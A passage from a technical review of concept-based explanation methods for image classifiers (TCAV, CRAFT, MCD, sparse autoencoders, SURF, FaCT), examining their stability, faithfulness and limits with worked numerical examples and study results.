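Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that an explanation should not rely on concepts that are harder to learn than the class itself. If a network can recognise bathrooms more easily than toilets, it seems odd to explain "bathroom" by "toilet". They trained linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the features of a ResNet-18 and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6 percent for concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene classes. On a set of bird photographs, the median was 2.3 percent for concepts and 65.9 percent for species.

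The comparison puts the concepts at a disadvantage because training had adjusted all of the scene classifier's layers to the scenes, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier on fixed features. A low score could also come from too few examples or a nonlinear encoding. It is still a good reason to distrust that concept's vector, because a vector that barely detects a concept gives little evidence of the concept's influence.

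People also struggle with long explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to mark which concepts appeared in ten images and to guess which of four classes the network had predicted. Each participant saw one kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 s | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 s | 63% |
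| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 s | 64% |
| Example images only | – | 12 s | 60% |

The proposed upper limit of 32 concepts rests mainly on participants' preferences, since 82 percent chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 percent chose 64. Going from 8 to 32 concepts made participants slower and worse at recognizing concepts, but hardly affected how well they predicted the network's output.

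### Moving to another layer

Vectors from different layers have different axes, so Nicolson and colleagues compared their effects instead. If $f$ turns the activations $a_1$ of one layer into those of a later layer, $a_2$, two vectors are consistent when

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

for every image. This is a very strict condition. Suppose $f$ sets negative values to zero and $v_1$ is 1. An activation of 2 becomes 3, which raises the output by 1, but an activation of −2 becomes −1, which leaves the output at 0. No single $v_2$ matches both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors can exist only if $f$ is linear apart from a part that repeats exactly along $v_1$, which is unlikely in a real network.

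In a ResNet-50, the vectors for "striped" in neighbouring layers were more consistent with each other than random vectors were. Some error remained even after the researchers optimised $v_2$ to remove it, so sampling noise alone does not explain the mismatch.

For TCAV, it may be enough that a concept pushes the class score in the same direction in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured this with

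$$\lvert 2(q - 0.5)\rvert$$

where $q$ is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is higher than for random vectors. If six of eight layers are above that level, the result is 0.5. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means an even split. The average was 0.87 for 16 concepts and 6 classes in the ResNet-50, but 14 percent of the values were 0.5 or lower. In networks trained on Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured shapes, the average was 0.84 and 23 percent of the values were 0.5 or lower.

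These conflicts occurred even when the vectors detected their concepts accurately. In one Elements network, the shape vectors were more than 93 percent accurate in every tested layer, yet "cross" counted for solid red squares in one layer and against them in the next. In the skin network, the ruler concept seemed to count for melanoma in one layer and against it in another, although the two vectors' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

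Consistent TCAV scores across layers do not prove that a vector represents the intended concept. Many of the medical concepts in the skin network had consistent scores, even though their vectors did not seem to represent those concepts.

The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between networks. Mikriukov and colleagues reported elsewhere in 2023 that different networks develop similar concepts at similar relative depths. But when they measured the stability of vectors with one weight per channel, it was highest in the sixth of ten tested layers in YOLOv5 and SSD and in the ninth in Faster R-CNN. The highest values were similar, between 0.88 and 0.92 in all six networks. Comparing each network's most stable layers is therefore better than comparing layers with the same number.

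### Position and related concepts

A CAV with separate weights for each position can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues map the length of the weight vector at each position. When they fitted CAVs to stripes on one side of the image, the weights were concentrated on that side.

A concept vector's dependence on position in the image can be useful. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while vectors for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from random vectors. This dependence can also reveal a bias in the example images. In the skin network, the vector for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the image. Flipping the example images at random made the vector more accurate but only slightly more even across the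 image.

A concept's vector can also reflect related concepts, a problem Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" received a high TCAV score for striped triangles, although the class did not depend on colour. Nicolson and colleagues think the network did not use red, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images. But red was a reliable sign of a triangle in these images, so a network could have used it and still recognised them all.

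### Noise and deliberate attacks

Local concept vectors can change substantially when the input is noisy. When Mikriukov and colleagues added 10 percent Gaussian noise, the correlation with the clean vector fell to between 0.47 and 0.85. They call the vectors robust, which is reasonable at the upper end of this range, but at 0.47 the clean weights account for only about 22 percent of the variance in the noisy ones. The mask might remain accurate even when the weights change, since many different vectors can outline the same object in one image. The mask could then be called robust, but clustering the vectors or searching for similar ones depends on the weights.

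Noise can also affect the gradients that TCAV uses. Mikriukov and colleagues' stability study compared ordinary gradients with averages over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image. With the original form of CAV in the first tested layer of ResNet-50, averaging changed the directional derivatives by 31 percent on average and flipped 146 of 1,500 signs. Of these, 80 became positive and 66 became negative, so the flips nearly cancelled out. In the last tested layer, no signs changed. Averaging is therefore most useful in early layers, especially when explaining a single image.

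An attacker can distort TCAV's results more than random noise can. Brown and Kvinge (2023) showed that small, deliberate changes to a concept's example images can alter the result without any change to the network. Collecting more examples from the same source does little to help if someone has tampered with all of them. Repeating the test with examples from an independent source would at least show that the two sets give different results.

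### Checks for a careful user

Most of these checks need no new labels. Comparing datasets does, and is worth the effort when a decision depends on the explanation.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Refit the vector at least 15 times with new random images and seeds | Low similarity between runs, or low accuracy on new images |
| Double the number of random images | The variance falls by much less than half |
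| Plot the directional derivatives along with the TCAV score | Many values close to zero |
| Fit a second vector to another dataset and test each on the other's images | Either vector stops detecting the concept |
| Replace the images that lack the concept | Opposite concepts become similar, or the TCAV score changes sides |
| Repeat the test in several layers | The concept helps the class in one layer and counts against it in another |
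| Compare the vector with those of related concepts | Unrelated concepts have similar vectors |
| Map the weights by position and flip the example images | The vector depends on a location that should not matter |

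## Whether the network uses what the concept vector shows

A concept vector can be accurate and stable even if the network never uses the concept. Suppose a layer has channels for wheels, windows and snow, and the score for "car" is 2 times the wheel activation plus 3 times the window activation. Snow has a weight of 0, so it doesn't affect the score even though the layer represents it. In a photograph where the activations are 1, 4 and 1, the score is 2 + 12 + 0 = 14.

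| Claim | Test | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be read from the layer | Detect or outline it in new images | True of all three concepts |
| The score is sensitive to the concept | Move the activations along the vector and see how the score changes | True of wheels and windows, but not of snow |
| The listed concepts account for the score | Compute the score from the listed concepts alone | Wheels alone give 2 of the 14, wheels and windows give all 14 |

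A high IoU or accuracy supports only the claim that the layer contains the concept, and TCAV's derivative supports only the claim that the network's output is sensitive to it. The importance scores of ICE and CRAFT come closer to showing that the network uses the concept, because they rank a set of concepts. Researchers still have to check that the scores and the ranking are correct.

### Deletion tests

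The usual check is to remove concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and measure how quickly the network's accuracy or class score falls. A steep fall supports the ranking. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), found that almost every discovery method came with its own version of this test or some other measure, and nobody had compared the measures with one another. ACE's test painted the concept's pixels grey, MCD's filled them in to match the surroundings, and CRAFT's set the concept's amount to zero inside the network.

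It is unclear how to remove one concept without affecting others. Suppose the vector for "wheel" is (1, 0), and the vector for "car" and the activation are both (0.8, 0.6), so the activation contains one unit of "car". Removing the activation's component along the wheel vector leaves (0, 0.6), which reduces its dot product with the car vector from 1 to 0.36. If the network's score then falls, the change in either concept could be responsible.

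Real erasure procedures have this problem too. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) erased concepts from activations and used separately fitted concept vectors to measure what remained. On pictures that showed wheels and no ears, the strength of "wheels" was 0.92 before erasure. Erasing wheels lowered it only to 0.79, while erasing ears lowered it to 0.84. The method translates each activation into CLIP's feature space and back, which may account for part of both drops.

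The altered activations may also be unlike any that real images produce. Suppose two channels are equal in every real image, and the class score is

$$a_1 + 5\max(0,\; a_1 - a_2 - 1)$$

For the activation (3, 3), the score is 3. The second term is zero for every real image, so channel 2 never affects the score in practice. Deleting channel 2 changes the activation to (3, 0) and raises the score to 13, so a deletion test would rate the channel as very influential. Kumar and Ahuja point to earlier research in which attackers exploited this gap between real and unrealistic inputs. The attackers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by changing its behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

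Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether for these reasons. I would be slightly less strict about the last hidden layer, where only a weighted sum follows and an unusual activation cannot trigger a hidden term like the one above, but overlap between concepts is still a problem there. A deletion test also checks only the order of the concepts, not how much of the score the whole list leaves out.

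### Rebuilding the scores from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja propose to compute the network's output from the explanation alone and compare it with the real output. The formula that does this is called a surrogate. They want it to be simple, because a person who reads the explanation has to make the same step mentally. It should also use the importances as well as the vectors, and it should be judged on all classes. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses

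$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, r_{i,k}$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the amount of class $i$'s concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance. The network's own constant for each class is left aside.

This formula has the same form as the last layer of a classifier. If a class has weights (3, 4), its weight vector has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Treating the direction as a concept vector and the length as its importance gives a perfect explanation of the class score. For the activation (2, 1), the amount of the concept is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Multiplying this by the importance gives 5 × 2 = 10, which equals the class score, 3 × 2 + 4 × 1.

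SURF reports two errors, averaged over the $N$ test images:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\lvert y_i - \hat y_i\rvert, \qquad \text{EMD} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\lvert p_i - \hat p_i\rvert$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $y$ the class scores and $p$ the probabilities computed from them. The EMD is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to turn the surrogate's probabilities into the true ones. If the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the surrogate's are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the EMD is 0.2, even though both have the same top class. The MAE counts all classes equally, so it can hide an error on the predicted class. The EMD mostly reflects the predicted class, but it always lies between 0 and 1 and is easier to compare across networks.

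Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on a case where they knew the right answer. They built the perfect explanation of a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the vectors. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step. They compared SURF with the measures introduced with ICE and ConceptSHAP, a discovery method that searches for vectors that preserve the network's accuracy. The table shows how often the surrogate and the network had the same top class, with the EMD in brackets.

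| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random vectors and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100% (0.000) | 100% (0.000) | 3.3% (0.882) |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0% (0.865) | 9.0% (0.865) | 97.6% (0.125) |
| SURF | 100% (0.000) | 97.5% (0.862) | 1.3% (0.883) |

ICE's measure rebuilds the activation from the concepts and runs it through the original last layer. It doesn't use the concepts' importance scores, so an explanation that ranks grass above wheels scores the same as one that ranks them correctly. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network, with about a million weights, to rebuild the activation. A network of that size can apparently find the class in random readings. The network's failure on the perfect explanation was probably a training problem, since weights that would work almost certainly exist.

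SURF's middle result also shows why agreement on the top class is a weak test. With random importances, the surrogate nearly always picked the right class but assigned most of the probability to the other classes.

### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven discovery methods, with five concepts per output. CDISCO, which earlier sections did not cover, computes its vectors by singular value decomposition and their importances from gradients. The table's first three columns are for the Caltech-101 network. The last column shows the surrogate's percentage accuracy in predicting attributes such as hair colour for a MobileNetV2 trained on celebrity portraits.

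| Method | MAE | EMD | Same top class | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 50.7 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 76.1 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 19.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 51.0 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 96.6 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 81.9 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaced about a fifth of the probability. The fully random explanation in the sanity check had an MAE of 3.17, so four of the seven methods reproduced the class scores no better than random vectors did. On a vision transformer that estimates age from a photograph, the autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO's was off by 32.6 years. The other methods did not fit that network or task.

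Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the "piano" vectors are unreliable on a picture of a crab, even though the surrogate needs a piano score for that picture too. Second, most of the methods are not designed to reproduce the class scores. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD are, but they can do so only by using a remainder that has no meaning for a user, such as MCD's orthogonal complement.

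Some of the errors may come from the scale of the importances. CRAFT usually had the right top class but a very high EMD, the same pattern as true vectors with random importances. Sobol indices have no sign, so multiplying amounts by them does not naturally give a class score. CRAFT's concepts could be better than this result suggests, although a user who reads the indices as weights would still be misled. MCD, by contrast, has an advantage because each of its five concepts is a subspace with many directions.

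As concepts were added, CRAFT, ICE, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP hardly improved or got worse on at least one of the two errors. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and then they levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, which qualifies the advantage that Grobrügge and colleagues had found with deletion.

Developers of sparse autoencoders usually report how closely the activations rebuilt from the concepts match the originals. Kumar and Ahuja object that the size of the mismatch does not determine the error in the output. If the activation is (3, 1) and the class weights are (0, 10), rebuilding the activation as (2, 1) leaves the class score at 10. Rebuilding it as (3, 0.5) halves the score, even though this is closer to the original.

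SURF applies only to the last layer. The output of an earlier layer passes through nonlinear operations before it produces the class score, so even a correct list of concepts at that layer need not add up to the score. SURF therefore provides no evidence for or against the vectors that Net2Vec and Mikriukov and colleagues fit in convolutional layers.

### Neurons that respond to an absence

A list of concepts can also be incomplete because it includes only what is in the picture. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied neurons that become more active when a concept is missing. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in an image if adding the concept would lower the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs both a negative connection from a detector of the concept and another source of activation.

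Suppose the score for "Irish setter" is $2a - 3b$, where $a$ responds to silky red fur and $b$ to a spaniel's snout. A setter with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ scores 4, while a spaniel with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ scores 1. The scores differ only because of the snout, which appears in no setter photograph. A heatmap of the setter therefore can't highlight it, and relevance propagation assigns $b$ zero relevance because $b$ contributes zero to the setter's score. ACE and CRAFT would also miss the snout because they search images of the class. The highest-scoring images would show red fur and no spaniels, so a viewer would think the score measures red fur.

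TCAV could detect the effect, since a small step along a vector for "spaniel snout" lowers the setter score, but the user would have to think of testing spaniel snouts on setters. Hesse and colleagues suggest two ways to find such concepts. One is to compute heatmaps for "setter" on pictures of other classes, where suppressing features appear with negative values. The other is to look at the images that make a neuron least active, measured before the network sets negative values to zero.

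They tested how common this is in three ImageNet classifiers. For each channel or neuron in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation.

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
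| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In VGG-19, a small patch of the least activating kind removed about two thirds of the activation, while a random patch removed a tenth, so damage to the picture explains little of the drop. An earlier method describes neurons with logical formulas, some of which include "NOT" concepts. Patches showing those concepts lowered the activation no more than random ones did. A formula such as "water AND NOT blue" can therefore fit a neuron's activations even if blue does not suppress the neuron.

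It is less certain how the networks use these neurons. Hesse and colleagues show channels that one dog breed activates and a similar breed suppresses, with Border collies and Leonbergers as one such pair. This could help a network tell similar breeds apart, but the evidence is only a few examples.

The consequences are clearer in their experiment with skin photographs. They pasted a colourful patch onto every benign training image and onto no malignant one, then trained networks with and without a penalty for relying on the patch. The usual penalty applies only to the score for the correct class, but theirs also covers the "malignant" score on benign images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

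| Training | No patches in the test images | Malignant test images with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51 | 0 |
| Penalty on presence | 77 | 17 |
| Penalty on presence and absence | 81 | 43 |

With the usual penalty, the network stopped treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion but still treated its absence as a sign of a malignant one. With the extended penalty, the network matched the 81 percent of a network trained without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that this penalty removed the bias. I doubt that it removed all of the bias, because the network still misclassified 57 percent of malignant lesions with a patch. Testing on images without patches cannot reveal these errors.

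Their analysis treats each concept as a single neuron, which they admit is a simplification.

### Minimal sets of concepts

Measuring one concept at a time can mislead when several concepts can do the same job. Suppose a network answers "ship" whenever 3 × harbour + 3 × boat + 1 × water exceeds 2, and all three are present. Erasing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so each looks unnecessary. Canizales and colleagues therefore search for sets of concepts. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set that keeps the prediction when everything else is erased, where "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do. Here {harbour} and {boat} both qualify. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction, here {harbour, boat}.

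Their concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, with a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words. They translate an image's activation into CLIP's feature space, erase concepts there, translate it back, and run the rest of the network. The method thus assumes that:

- a single direction represents each concept;
- a linear map connects the two feature spaces;
- the vocabulary contains the concepts that matter;
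- erasing a concept leaves the others intact.

The translation was a weak point in VGG-19. On one set of images, translating to CLIP and back without erasing anything lowered the strength of "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44. Erasing "horns" lowered it from there only to 0.28.

Proving that a set is sufficient would require checking every combination of the remaining concepts, and 300 concepts have $2^{300}$ combinations. Canizales and colleagues therefore also assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original one, so they need only a single check with everything else erased. They tested this assumption by adding up to ten random concepts to sets they had found. The prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 percent of checks, depending on the network and class, so at the lower end, calling a set "sufficient" means little more than that it preserved the prediction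 in the original check.

They prove that the definition of a contrastive explanation does not depend on this assumption, but two of their three search algorithms do, because they shrink a set of concepts by dropping one at a time. Without the assumption, these algorithms could miss a much smaller subset that also changes the prediction.

Ten or fewer explanations usually covered all the images that Canizales and colleagues included for a class or type of mistake. Some were sensible, such as {harbour} for ships and {forest} for deer. Others were strange, such as "fairy" and "coal", which were among the most common explanations for satellite pictures of annual crops. Canizales and colleagues treat the strange concepts as possible signs of spurious reasoning. The vectors could also be wrong, because the words come from CLIP's text encoder and nobody has checked what the directions detect in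 satellite pictures.

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) guarantees that a set of neurons is sufficient for a prediction by assuming more about the network. The layer must feed directly into the final weighted sums, and every activation must lie between 0 and 1, which a sigmoid ensures. A set is then sufficient if the predicted class wins even when all the other neurons take their worst possible values.

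Suppose two classes have equal constants, the difference between their weights is (4, 1, −2), and the activation is (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). Fixing only neuron 1 guarantees a lead of at least 3.6 + 0 − 2 = 1.6, because the worst value is 0 for neuron 2 and 1 for neuron 3. So {1} is sufficient. But {2, 3} is also sufficient, with a lead of at least 0 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Neuron 3 counts against the class but belongs to this set because its activation is low, so the method can treat a neuron's low activation as evidence for the class. The sufficient set is not unique, and which one the search returns depends on the order in which it drops neurons.

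The guarantee requires many neurons. On a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds, the sets contained on average between 354 and 434 of the 512 neurons, depending on the search rule. One likely reason is that the guarantee covers every combination of values between 0 and 1, including combinations that no photograph would produce. Hoarau and colleagues also call each neuron a concept whether or not it means anything to a person, so a set can be proven sufficient even if nobody can name what its neurons represent. They show users a heatmap instead of a list.

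### Networks built to add up

Another response is to change the network so that its output depends only on the concepts in the explanation. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, insert a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and pass only the rebuilt activation on to the later layers. They use B-cos networks, whose layers have no added constants. For a weight vector $w$ of length 1, such a layer computes

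$$(w \cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x, w)\rvert^{B-1}$$

where $B$ is a fixed number. For any given input, this equals a weighted sum of the input's values. With $B = 2$, $w = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The effective weights are (0.6, 0), and the contributions are 1.8 and 0. Chaining such layers gives every concept a contribution to each class score, and the contributions add up to the score exactly. The autoencoder has no constants either, since a constant would belong to no concept.

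The networks lost less than 3 percent in ImageNet accuracy compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. All classes share the same concepts, which helps to explain mistakes. When one network mistook a basketball picture for volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both sports.

In deletion tests, removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the scores faster than removing them in the order given by gradients or Sobol indices. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used only 4 sampling rounds, compared with 32 in CRAFT. With thousands of concepts, even 4 rounds took more than 32,000 runs per image. In earlier layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image. These are probably averages that the autoencoder needs to rebuild any activation, so they strongly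 affect the output, but a user can learn nothing about a particular image from them. Ranking by contribution still worked best when the researchers left these concepts in place.

FaCT explains only the rebuilt network, so it cannot be used to check an ordinary ResNet already in use. It also relies on the autoencoder's concepts being meaningful to people. In a study, 38 volunteers rated these concepts as much easier to interpret than the network's own channels.

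Contributions that sum exactly to the output also do not show how the output would change if a concept changed, because the effective weights depend on the input. In the example above, the second value contributes 0, but removing it changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. The second value was suppressing the output despite its contribution of 0.
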